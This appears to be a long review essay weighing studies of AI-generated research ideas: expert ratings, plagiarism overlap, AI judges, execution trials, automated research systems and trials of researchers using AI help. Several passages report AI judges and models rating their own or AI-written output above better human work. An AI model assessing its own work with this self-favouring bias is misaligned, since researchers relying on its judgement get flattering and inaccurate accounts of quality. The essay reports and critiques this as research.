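A researcher who gives an idea 4 out of 10 in March and 8 in April may not have changed her mind. Random variation affects comparisons between two ideas in roughly the same way, so if she gives her own idea a 5 and the model's an 8, the gap could easily be noise.

Averages over many people are much steadier than individual scores. Across the 63 researchers, the average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The first version of the paper reported a significant upward drift, but this interval, from the revised version, includes zero. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. Individual scores clearly fluctuate, but it's uncertain whether researchers as a group became more generous.

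The novelty gap of 0.76 points in Si's result is about a sixth of the change that would count for a single rater. It appears only in the average over many ideas and reviewers, so a researcher can infer almost nothing from it about whether a particular AI idea is better than her own.

Reviewers also disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, agreement was 66% for finished papers at NeurIPS and 72% for language model papers at ICLR, both leading AI conferences. Because the scores are so noisy, the lack of a significant difference in feasibility is weak evidence that the AI ideas were as feasible as the human ones.

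In the Duke study, unlike Si's, the human ideas received much higher overall scores than the AI ideas in both rounds. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen the human ideas from recent, cited papers, so those ideas had already passed testing and peer review. Together, the two studies suggest that AI ideas can look better than those an expert comes up with in a few hours but worse than those she eventually publishes, though the studies covered different fields and used different rating scales.

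### Overlap with earlier work

A reviewer can call an idea novel because she hasn't read the paper it repeats. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents might be plagiarised and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with Si's program, four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

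The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of an existing method). Gupta and Pruthi then checked every score of 4 or 5 by writing to the source papers' authors, and confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The figure was 36% with the cases where they couldn't reach the original authors included.

Two of Si's four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One, a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answer, matched an existing paper step by step, with a "resonance graph" in place of the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a standard mathematical object. Si's reviewers had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either human or AI ideas.

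Gupta and Pruthi had no human proposals for comparison, so the study can't show that AI ideas overlap with earlier work more than human ideas do. Telling the experts to expect plagiarism may also have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the source paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the confirmed scores already include these reductions, and the experts probably missed other sources because they had limited time.

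Software was little help in detecting plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi had a language model deliberately disguise published papers as new proposals, then tested several detectors on them. The main difficulty was finding the source paper. A model given both the proposal and its source recognised the copy about 89% of the time, but models that first had to find the source with a search engine caught 51% or 69% of the copies, depending on the model. The plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 it was given.

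Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later built a much better detector in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. It breaks a proposal into separate claims, such as the problem, method and expected result, and compares each with claims from earlier papers. It caught 97% of disguised papers while wrongly rejecting only 1.5% of new ideas that researchers later published in some form. However, it only had to find each source among at most 20 papers. A researcher checking a chatbot's suggestion has to search the whole literature, which is where Gupta and Pruthi found that most of the failures occur.

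Liu and colleagues also audited seven existing checks and found that those that rejected the most old ideas also tended to reject the most good new ones. A strict filter can therefore keep a researcher from repeating old work but also discard the best idea of the session.

### AI models as judges of ideas

Expert reviews take a lot of time. Si's reviewers spent 32 minutes on each review, or more than an hour per idea. Developers of brainstorming systems therefore often have a language model score the ideas instead, and some systems use these scores to select which ideas to show users.

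AI judges' scores agree only weakly with experts' scores. Si's best AI judge matched the reviewers' ranking 53% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers matched one another. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the same reviewers' scores and those of their own AI judges of originality and novelty. Bao and colleagues tested several models, including one that could search the web, on their much larger set of ratings, and none had a correlation above 0.35 for novelty, feasibility or probability.

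This is partly because no judge can closely match noisy scores. But Bao and colleagues also found consistent errors. The AI judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists rated weak ones harshly. The judges also favoured AI hypotheses. On a scale of 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. An AI judge in a trial of AI-assisted research proposals showed a similar preference. A chatbot is therefore likely to overrate the originality of its own ideas when a researcher asks about them.

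Training on expert ratings helps a model predict experts' judgments. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on their scientists' preferences. Given two biology hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, it picked the one that scientist found more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, independent reviewers at academic conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, although that is a different task.

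When AI models judge the novelty of ideas, the wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on conference submissions whose reviewers had agreed about their originality, and on AI-generated ideas. In one version of the task, they told the model that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. This addition could reverse a model's answer on more than half of the pairs and change its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. It made one model more accurate and another less. Giving the models related papers or more time to reason made little difference.

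Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI ideas, all generated from a single simple prompt, were less novel than the best conference papers. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing their source chose the human idea every time, which supports the assumption. Even if the assumption were wrong, the AI judge's instability across prompts would be a problem, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. If a developer reports that an AI judge rated a new brainstorming tool's ideas as more novel, a different but equally sensible judging prompt might have shown no improvement.

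### Research taste

Rating ideas one at a time can also hide what they have in common. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified the human and AI ideas by motivation and method.

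Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, were meant to bridge separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the AI ideas and 5% of the human ones. Human researchers more often set out to explain a result, measure something or expose a failure.

The prompt may account for some of this difference. Chen and colleagues asked the models to find gaps across the papers they received, which invites proposals that connect them. The human ideas came from finished papers that had passed peer review, so any clumsy combinations had probably dropped out. Bao and colleagues found reasoning models to be as diverse as people, but they measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning. By that measure, a hundred proposals on different subjects could count as diverse even if they all suggested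 combining two existing methods.

The way a system uses a model also shapes its ideas. Yu and colleagues ran several idea-generating systems on the same model, GPT-5.4, and had AI judges score the results from 1 to 10. Si's program scored 7.2 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility, while the idea stage of The AI Scientist scored 4.7 and 7.9. AI judges are unreliable, but a difference this large suggests that a researcher can get bold or cautious ideas from one model depending on how she asks. No single rating study can therefore establish how novel AI ideas are in general.

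For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six language models access to the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. As a benchmark, the team also measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The AI proposals' resemblance to the papers was about 26% of this benchmark in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Proposals often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper but much less often a concrete approach or research plan.

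A low match might mean that a proposal is an opportunity everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored below the 2026 papers, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. At least some of the six models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better. The experts also compared untested proposals with finished research, as in the Duke study.

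The small gap in presentation matters for brainstorming because a researcher reading a chatbot's proposal sees the presentation, which is what AI does best. AI is worst at choosing an approach that will work, and that weakness shows only when somebody tries the approach.

### From ratings to speed

If blinded experts give a set of ideas a high average rating, they found those ideas novel or promising compared with the others they read. That is useful to know, because a model whose ideas experts immediately dismissed would be unlikely to help anyone. But high ratings are far from enough to show that research would go faster.

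None of these studies measured uplift, or how much AI helps researchers. Si and colleagues compared a model working alone with researchers working alone, so they didn't test researchers who brainstorm with AI. Even a highly rated idea from a model may not help a researcher, for example if it scores 6 and she would have thought of one that scores 7 on her own.

Ratings could still speed up research if they helped a researcher choose among ideas. Suppose she has ten ideas whose true values follow a bell curve, and she pursues the one with the highest rating. On average, its value will be 1.54 × *r* standard deviations above the mean, where *r* is the correlation between ratings and true value. She would gain 1.54 standard deviations if the ratings were perfect and 0.46 if the correlation were 0.3. If the correlation were zero, she would do no better than choosing at random.

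Nobody knows what *r* is for research ideas in general, and it may be low. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' survey describes MLRC-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents develop and test methods for seven machine-learning research competitions. The correlation between how novel the methods seemed and how well they worked was −0.06, so choosing the most novel-looking method would not have helped anyone win. The novelty ratings could still be accurate, because novelty and effectiveness are different qualities.

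A rating also doesn't measure time. Two ideas can both score 7 even if one needs a week of experiments and the other a year, and the score doesn't show how soon a researcher could recognise a failure and move on. The ranking can also change once the work begins. When researchers carried out human and AI ideas for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the human ideas overtook the AI ideas on many measures.

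## What happens when AI ideas are carried out

In an execution test, people or machines carry out ideas and judges assess the results. Si and colleagues ran the first large one, paying researchers to turn a sample of the ideas from their rating study into finished projects.

### The trial

Each researcher named the topics they were willing to work on and was randomly assigned an idea on one of those topics, without learning whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. If they had chosen for themselves, they would probably have picked the ideas that looked best. They had three months and earned $20 an hour, plus $600 for finishing. Of the 43 who finished, 19 had a human idea and 24 had an AI idea. They worked 103 hours on average, and each submitted their code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, also without knowing the source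 of the idea.

The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Reviewers found the projects based on human and AI ideas about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. Researchers spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones (94 hours compared with 113) but said they knew the AI ideas' topics slightly better. Careless work on the AI ideas therefore probably does not explain the results that followed.

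| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points on novelty and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores barely changed on either. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but scored lower on all four afterwards.

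Neither group scored well. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 means a paper isn't good enough for a major AI conference, and an effectiveness score of 5 means mixed results against existing methods. The two groups' scores also overlapped a lot. In eight projects that Si and colleagues picked at random to publish as examples, overall scores ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 for human ideas and 2.3 to 5.0 for AI ideas.

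### What the statistics support

Si and colleagues measured how much each idea's score changed from before to after execution, then compared the average change for AI and human ideas. Scores fell further for AI ideas than for human ideas, and the difference was 1.04 points on novelty, 1.84 on excitement, 1.83 on effectiveness and 1.35 overall. All four differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, was 0.025 for novelty and 0.004 or less for the others.

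The human lead in the final scores is much less certain. As in the rating study, reviews of the same project aren't independent. Averaging each project's reviews leaves 43 data points, and none of the differences between human and AI ideas is significant. The p-value is 0.175 for the overall score and higher for novelty and effectiveness. If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty.

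The second analysis is the right one for comparing the groups, because Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas, not reviews. The first was also more lenient because it tested only for a human lead, which halves the p-value. Halving 0.175 gives about 0.09, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The drops can differ significantly even when the final scores don't, because the difference in drops is the AI ideas' lead before execution plus the human ideas' lead afterwards. For the overall score, that is 0.79 + 0.56 = 1.35. For novelty, it is 0.87 + 0.17 = 1.04, so most of the novelty result comes from the AI ideas losing their earlier lead. The trial is good evidence that the AI ideas were initially rated too highly, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

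The early ratings were also weak predictors of which ideas would succeed. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, none of the correlations exceeded 0.21. These estimates are rough because, with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and noise in the final reviews lowers the measured value. If the true correlation were 0.17, a researcher who pursued the best-rated of ten ideas would gain about 0.26 standard deviations over choosing at random, compared with 1.54 if the ratings were perfect.

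### Why the AI ideas fell further

One possible reason is that the first reviewers overlooked practical flaws. They had no results, so they often assumed that a method would work. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. The researchers who carried out the ideas found problems that a reader could easily miss. One AI proposal relied on nonexistent data about ethical dilemmas. Another planned to study how language varies between social groups using two datasets that lacked the necessary information about speakers.

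The AI proposals also included more work than could be done in a three-month project. Six of them planned evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluations. None of the human ideas needed this change. The planned human study had been a major reason for at least one AI idea's high excitement score. But when Si and colleagues removed all six ideas from the analysis, the drop in the AI ideas' scores was slightly larger, so these substitutions can't explain the overall pattern.

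Reviewers may also hold a finished paper to a higher standard than a proposal. They complained about missing comparisons, weak analysis and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned when reviewing the proposals. This probably explains why the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall even though their other scores held steady. If the stricter standard lowered the AI ideas' overall score by the same amount, it accounts for about a third of their drop of nearly two points. It may have lowered their score more, because reviewers who look closely at experiments will mark down a badly planned one.

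Luck is the third candidate. Suppose 100 ideas all deserve a 5, and each score is wrong by 2 points, upwards or downwards with equal probability. About fifty ideas will score 7 and fifty will score 3. A researcher who carries out only the ideas that scored 7, and then asks new judges to rate them, will see an average of about 5. The ideas appear to have lost 2 points, though nothing about them has changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. When two sets of scores have the same average and spread, and a correlation of *r*, the expected second score is

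second score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

With an average of 5 and a correlation of 0.3, an idea that first scores 8 should score 5.9 the second time.

Si and colleagues picked ideas at random rather than for their high scores, which removes most of the regression to the mean, but a small random sample can still start high by chance. The 24 AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the rating study. The 19 human ideas started at 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas. If both groups returned to those averages, the AI ideas would fall by about 0.5 points and the human ideas would rise by about 0.3, which could explain up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' drops. On novelty, both groups started close to their averages, so regression to the mean explains almost none of the difference.

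That leaves at least a point on effectiveness to explain. The most likely cause is that reviewers expected the AI methods to work, and many of the methods didn't. The luck problem is worse for a researcher using a chatbot than it was in the trial, because she picks the most impressive of twelve suggestions. She should expect that suggestion to disappoint her even if the model's ideas are as good as her own.

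### Dropouts, fixed ideas and an old model

Of the 66 people who joined the trial, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and Si and colleagues attributed the other dropouts to personal reasons. People may give personal reasons for leaving a project that is going badly. If that happened more often with one kind of idea, the completed projects of that kind would look better than they should. All 43 ideas that were carried out concerned ways of prompting language models, and the 24 AI ideas among them came from a model released in 2024.

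The ban on changing the method matters more for brainstorming. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, traced how eight AI research ideas developed from the first version to the last. In every case, a result or paper led the researchers to change one part of the idea. One team wanted a model to describe tables in words after training on only a few hundred examples. The team's first experiment showed that the model easily learned to copy facts from the table but not to write fluently. The team kept the copying mechanism and replaced the rest with a language model that could already write. Si's participants could not have made a change like that. The trial therefore measured how good the ideas were as written, but a flawed idea can still be a useful starting point for an expert.

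Stronger AI judges may not make execution unnecessary either. Li and Chen took early versions of 26 research ideas and had a language model rewrite each one without testing anything. A newer model then compared each rewrite with the version the researchers later carried out, described without its results. It chose the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10, and in the other 3 its choice changed when the order was switched. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so some of them may have been better. Still, the judge often failed to distinguish an idea that had led to a published paper from one that nobody had tried.

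### A proof as a test

In May 2026 an AI idea passed a much stricter test than peer review. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid gives *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, but that power falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of the best possible arrangement. The model proved that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements with at least

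*n*^(1 + δ) pairs

where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. Experts in algebraic number theory already knew these systems but had not expected them to matter for this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It connected two separate bodies of work, as language models tend to do when asked for research ideas, and in this case the connection was valid.

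Mathematics suits this way of working because bad ideas can be discarded quickly. A wrong proof contains a step that fails, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can find it without running an experiment. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. Finding one that works would take about 100,000 hours at 100 hours per test, as in Si's trial, but about 17 hours at one minute per test. Checking a long proof takes far more than a minute, and OpenAI needed a group of outside mathematicians to check this one. But their check settled the question, whereas Si's reviewers could still disagree about a finished project.

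The disproof shows what a model can do alone, not how much it helps an expert. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve this problem for nearly 80 years, so it is unusually clear what would have happened without the model. But OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and announced a success, so a mathematician can't infer from the result how often a model would help with her own problems. Erdős had also already supplied the question, and finding a good question is a large part of what researchers want from brainstorming. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. They clearly built on the model's idea, but nobody has measured how much more they achieved that year because of it.

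### Automated execution

Parts of machine learning come close to mathematics in this respect, because a program can run an experiment and score the result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose ideas, write the code and run the experiments. They asked it both to improve a method for teaching a small model to solve mathematics problems and to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

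The system worked in ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, it split its effort between new ideas and variations on those that had beaten the starting method. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on the first problem and 90% on the second.

| Problem | Starting method | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
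| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the first problem, the AI system narrowly beat the best student in a Stanford course. On the second, the best human entry in a public competition was more than nine times faster than the AI system's solution.

Most of the ideas were poor. On the mathematics problem, proposals for new algorithms averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model, which is worse than the method they were supposed to improve. The system succeeded because it could try hundreds of them. People needed 103 hours per idea in the earlier trial, so 800 ideas would take about 40 years of full-time work. The winning entry on the mathematics problem was also hardly a new idea. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler, standard method worked better here and then tuned its settings. Nobody tested whether any of the gains would carry over to larger models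 or other data.

Si and Yang's team also tried training a model to produce better ideas by rewarding it when its ideas got good results. The average idea improved, but the best one did not, because the model learned to propose safe ideas. On the training-time problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. A researcher looking for one excellent idea would have been better off with the model before this training.

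Automated execution can also change the ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran 40 ideas through an automated research system. Ten ideas came from each of four sources: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations of concepts, and their own method, which looks for plausible combinations that researchers are unlikely to think of. Two of Claude's ten ideas concerned interpretability, the study of how models work internally. After the system refined and tested Claude's ideas, eight of the ten reports were about interpretability. A researcher who gives an AI agent an unusual idea may therefore get back a report on a more familiar one.

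Before execution, people rating the ideas blind had scored the random combinations slightly above Gemini's ideas. After execution, an AI judge ranked the random combinations clearly last. The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between reports, more often than the experts agreed with each other. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten ideas from each source and the judges before and after execution were different, but it fits the pattern in Si's trial.

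*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a harder test of invention that the research group Epoch AI has given to newer models. AI agents try to discover a machine-learning technique that performs as well as one from a recent human paper that the models have never seen. In October 2026 the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison is demanding because the human paper succeeded, and the test leaves out researchers who tried other ideas that failed. The test also covers only one technique so far. Even so, the result suggests that being able to run experiments doesn't by itself lead a model to a good new idea.

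### Research without a quick score

Much research cannot be scored automatically. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones, scoring ideas and execution separately. The AI papers were worse on both, by 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.098, so good execution in an AI paper is little evidence that the idea behind it was good.

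Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. The first round, in October 2026, included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

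These weaknesses matter more when the researcher has to reject the failures herself than when a proof checker or a benchmark does it, because with an automatic check the system can keep trying until something passes. However, Epoch's test graded models working alone. An employee who knows which of her ideas are stale might still get something useful from a model that doesn't know this.

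## Trials that gave researchers AI help

A model that does poor research alone might still help an expert. To test this, an experiment has to leave a person in charge and vary only the help they get from AI. Several studies have done this since 2024, but most evaluated a document written within days or weeks, long before anyone could know whether the research would succeed.

### An AI partner or a human partner

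In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked 35 teams of undergraduate and graduate students to write one-page research proposals on set questions about machine learning and language processing. Students worked with AI in 18 teams and with each other in the other 17. Each team submitted a first version and a revised one a week later, making 70 proposals. Human reviewers scored them from 1 to 5.

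| Average overall score | First version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI partner | 3.39 | 3.52 | +0.13 |
| Human partner | 3.29 | 3.53 | +0.24 |

Across both versions, the proposals written with AI scored 0.04 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. Scores typically varied by about half a point between proposals, so this interval includes both a moderate disadvantage and a fairly large advantage. The study found no benefit from AI but was too small to rule one out. Revision raised scores by 0.18 points on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.30). The teams with human partners improved more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

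The AI teams scored 0.19 points higher for novelty and 0.22 points lower for feasibility. Neither difference was statistically significant, though Si's reviewers had also rated ideas written by a model alone as more novel and slightly less feasible.

The two groups also worked on mostly different problems, with only one of the 20 research questions going to teams in both conditions. One question was about a model to predict house prices, while another was about whether someone can recover a prompt from a language model's answer. If one group had more of the questions that lend themselves to good proposals, this could have hidden a benefit from AI or created a false one. Chen and colleagues therefore report an association and don't claim that AI caused the difference.

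Nobody in the study worked without a human or AI partner, so it can't measure uplift. If a student would have scored 3.2 alone, both kinds of partner helped by about the same amount, but if she would have scored 3.4, neither helped much. The survey records identify 19 participants in the AI condition and 31 in the human-partner condition, which suggests that most AI teams were a single student and most human teams were pairs. If so, one student with AI did about as well as two without it, which would save labor provided the single students didn't spend twice as long on their proposals.

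Participants in the AI condition also rated how much AI speeds up the search for research ideas, on a scale where 3 means moderately faster and 4 means significantly faster. On average, they expected 3.53 before the study and reported 3.21 afterwards. They found AI more helpful than they had expected (3.57 compared with 3.25) and thought its output needed less work than they had expected (3.21 compared with 3.60). Researchers can therefore find AI more useful than they expected even when they think it saves less time. The changes are small, come from at most 19 people, and may partly reflect who responded, since some people answered only one of the two surveys. The speed ratings are also impressions, because nobody timed the same students without AI.

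Chen and colleagues also had AI models score the proposals. GPT-4.1, whose scores were closest to those of the human reviewers, gave proposals written with AI an average of 3.90 across six ratings and those written without it 3.76. The human reviewers gave both groups an average of 3.61. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers differed most on how broadly an idea would apply. On that rating, GPT-4.1 scored the proposals written with AI 0.35 points higher than the others, while the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

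The evidence for this bias is weaker than it first looks. The direct test of whether GPT-4.1's preference differed from the human reviewers' gave a p-value of 0.059, and it counted each team's two versions as separate proposals. But the bias is in the same direction as the AI judges' preference for AI hypotheses in Bao's much larger study. A developer who tested a brainstorming tool with GPT-4.1 as the only judge could report an improvement that human readers wouldn't notice.

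### Feedback on finished papers

In a far larger experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31,020 preprints from 150 fields to two groups. All were first posted between January and June 2024. For 15,542 preprints, the authors received an email linking to AI-written feedback, which reviewed the paper, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. For the other 15,478, the authors received nothing. Wang and colleagues then counted the revised versions that authors posted over the next month.

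Papers in the feedback group had 0.044 revisions on average, compared with 0.039 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but the absolute increase of 0.005 is small because authors rarely post revisions in a given month. It amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the feedback group.

This average includes authors who never opened the feedback. If the email affected only those who read it,

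effect on readers = average effect / share of authors who read it

If a quarter of them read the feedback, it led to about one extra revision for every 50 papers among those who read it.

Some of the effect may have come from receiving any email about the paper, which could remind an author to finish a revision she had been putting off. A placebo email with no advice about the paper would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues decided against one because authors might have dismissed it as spam. They point instead to signs that authors engaged with the content of the feedback. Authors in the feedback group tended to make more substantive changes, though this analysis was exploratory. Among authors who had previously used little AI in their writing, the estimated share of AI-written text in abstracts over the following year was 15.0% in the feedback group and 14.2% in the control group.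 This suggests that the email changed some authors' habits, but it might have done so simply by reminding them that AI tools exist.

Feedback on a finished paper also differs from brainstorming. By the time the email arrived, the authors had chosen their question, done the work and written it up. Feedback could improve the explanation or point out a missing analysis, but it couldn't steer them away from a bad project. Changing which projects people take on is probably the main way brainstorming could speed up research, and this experiment didn't test it.

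Revisions also don't measure progress. An author might post one to fix a serious error or just to correct punctuation, and a good paper may need none. She might also spend two weeks on an unimportant analysis that the AI suggested, which would add a revision but slow her research.

### A weekend of writing

*Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing* (Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of Mannheim. In September 2024, 22 early-career social scientists brought drafts to a three-day writing sprint. Some had unrestricted access to GPT-4, and the others had no AI. Experts rated each manuscript on six qualities before and after the sprint. AI improved clarity by 0.49 points and coherence by 0.43, but had no detectable effect on originality, methodological rigour, depth of analysis or use of the literature.

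With 22 participants, only a large effect on originality would have been detectable. The drafts also existed before the sprint began, so most of their ideas were already fixed. Even the improvement in clarity is borderline. Its p-value was 0.009, slightly above the threshold of about 0.008 (0.05 / 6) that a Bonferroni correction for six measures requires.

The participants also kept journals, which the team searched for changes in vocabulary. Ratkovic and colleagues report that people with AI used more words about process and fewer about time, and suggest that AI had freed their attention for other things. Wendering, Ratkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from an AI-Sprint*, report that the same journals contained more words about action and time, and take this as a sign of greater momentum. The two papers report opposite changes in words about time, yet both present the change as favourable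 to AI. Word counts from a journal are therefore poor evidence that a researcher was thinking better or working faster.

Wendering and colleagues call their results a snapshot, because stronger reasoning models had come out a week before the sprint. They propose that universities repeat the event regularly with the same rating scheme. That would show whether better models improve originality as well as prose.

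### The bottleneck in assessing ideas

The main difficulty in the 100-minute research sprint at Microsoft was the time it took to judge ideas. Sankaran and Banerjee call this a consumption bottleneck, meaning that AI produces material faster than a team can read it closely enough to catch a serious mistake. By comparison, an author can usually tell within a minute whether a rewritten paragraph is clearer.

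The teams changed how they worked as a result. After about half an hour, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the stage where a mistake would have been hardest to undo. Another had told the model to argue against the team's ideas, but stopped for lack of time. Team members also lost track of each other's work because each was talking to a model privately. One shared a summary by Claude full of acronyms the others couldn't follow. When the organisers asked what the teams would change, all of them wanted to go through the stages together instead of working in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

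Private sessions make the bottleneck worse, as a made-up example shows. Four researchers each collect five suggestions from a model, and each suggestion takes two minutes to judge. They finish in 10 minutes if they each judge their own, but discussing all twenty as a team takes 40 minutes, nearly half of a session like Microsoft's. If they judge separately, though, the one person who could have spotted a fatal flaw in an idea may never see it.

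Sankaran and Banerjee offer the bottleneck only as a hypothesis, because the sprint had no control group and nobody scored the papers. Unclear roles or the deadline could have caused the same trouble without AI. They suggest testing it with tools that hold back new AI output until the team has reviewed the output it already has. If the hypothesis is right, teams using these tools should leave less unchecked material in the final paper.

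Better models could either reduce or increase the time researchers spend checking suggestions, because more reliable suggestions need less checking but faster models produce more of them. While the teams were working, an automated system wrote a complete paper on the same problem with no human help. Nobody assessed the paper's quality, so someone would still have to spend time judging the research.

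Telling people how to use AI doesn't necessarily help either. Sankaran and Banerjee cite a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap, in which some pairs talked a problem through and then had Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. Differences in session times and in who dropped out make the cause uncertain, and the participants were not researchers. Still, the result doesn't support the sensible-sounding advice to talk a problem through before prompting.

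### The materials study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide the evidence that all these studies lack. It described an experiment with 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large American company. The company had supposedly given its teams an AI tool for inventing new compounds, in three waves chosen at random. Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the study followed the AI's ideas through testing and into product prototypes.

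None of these figures is evidence about AI. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student, disowned the paper in May 2025. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

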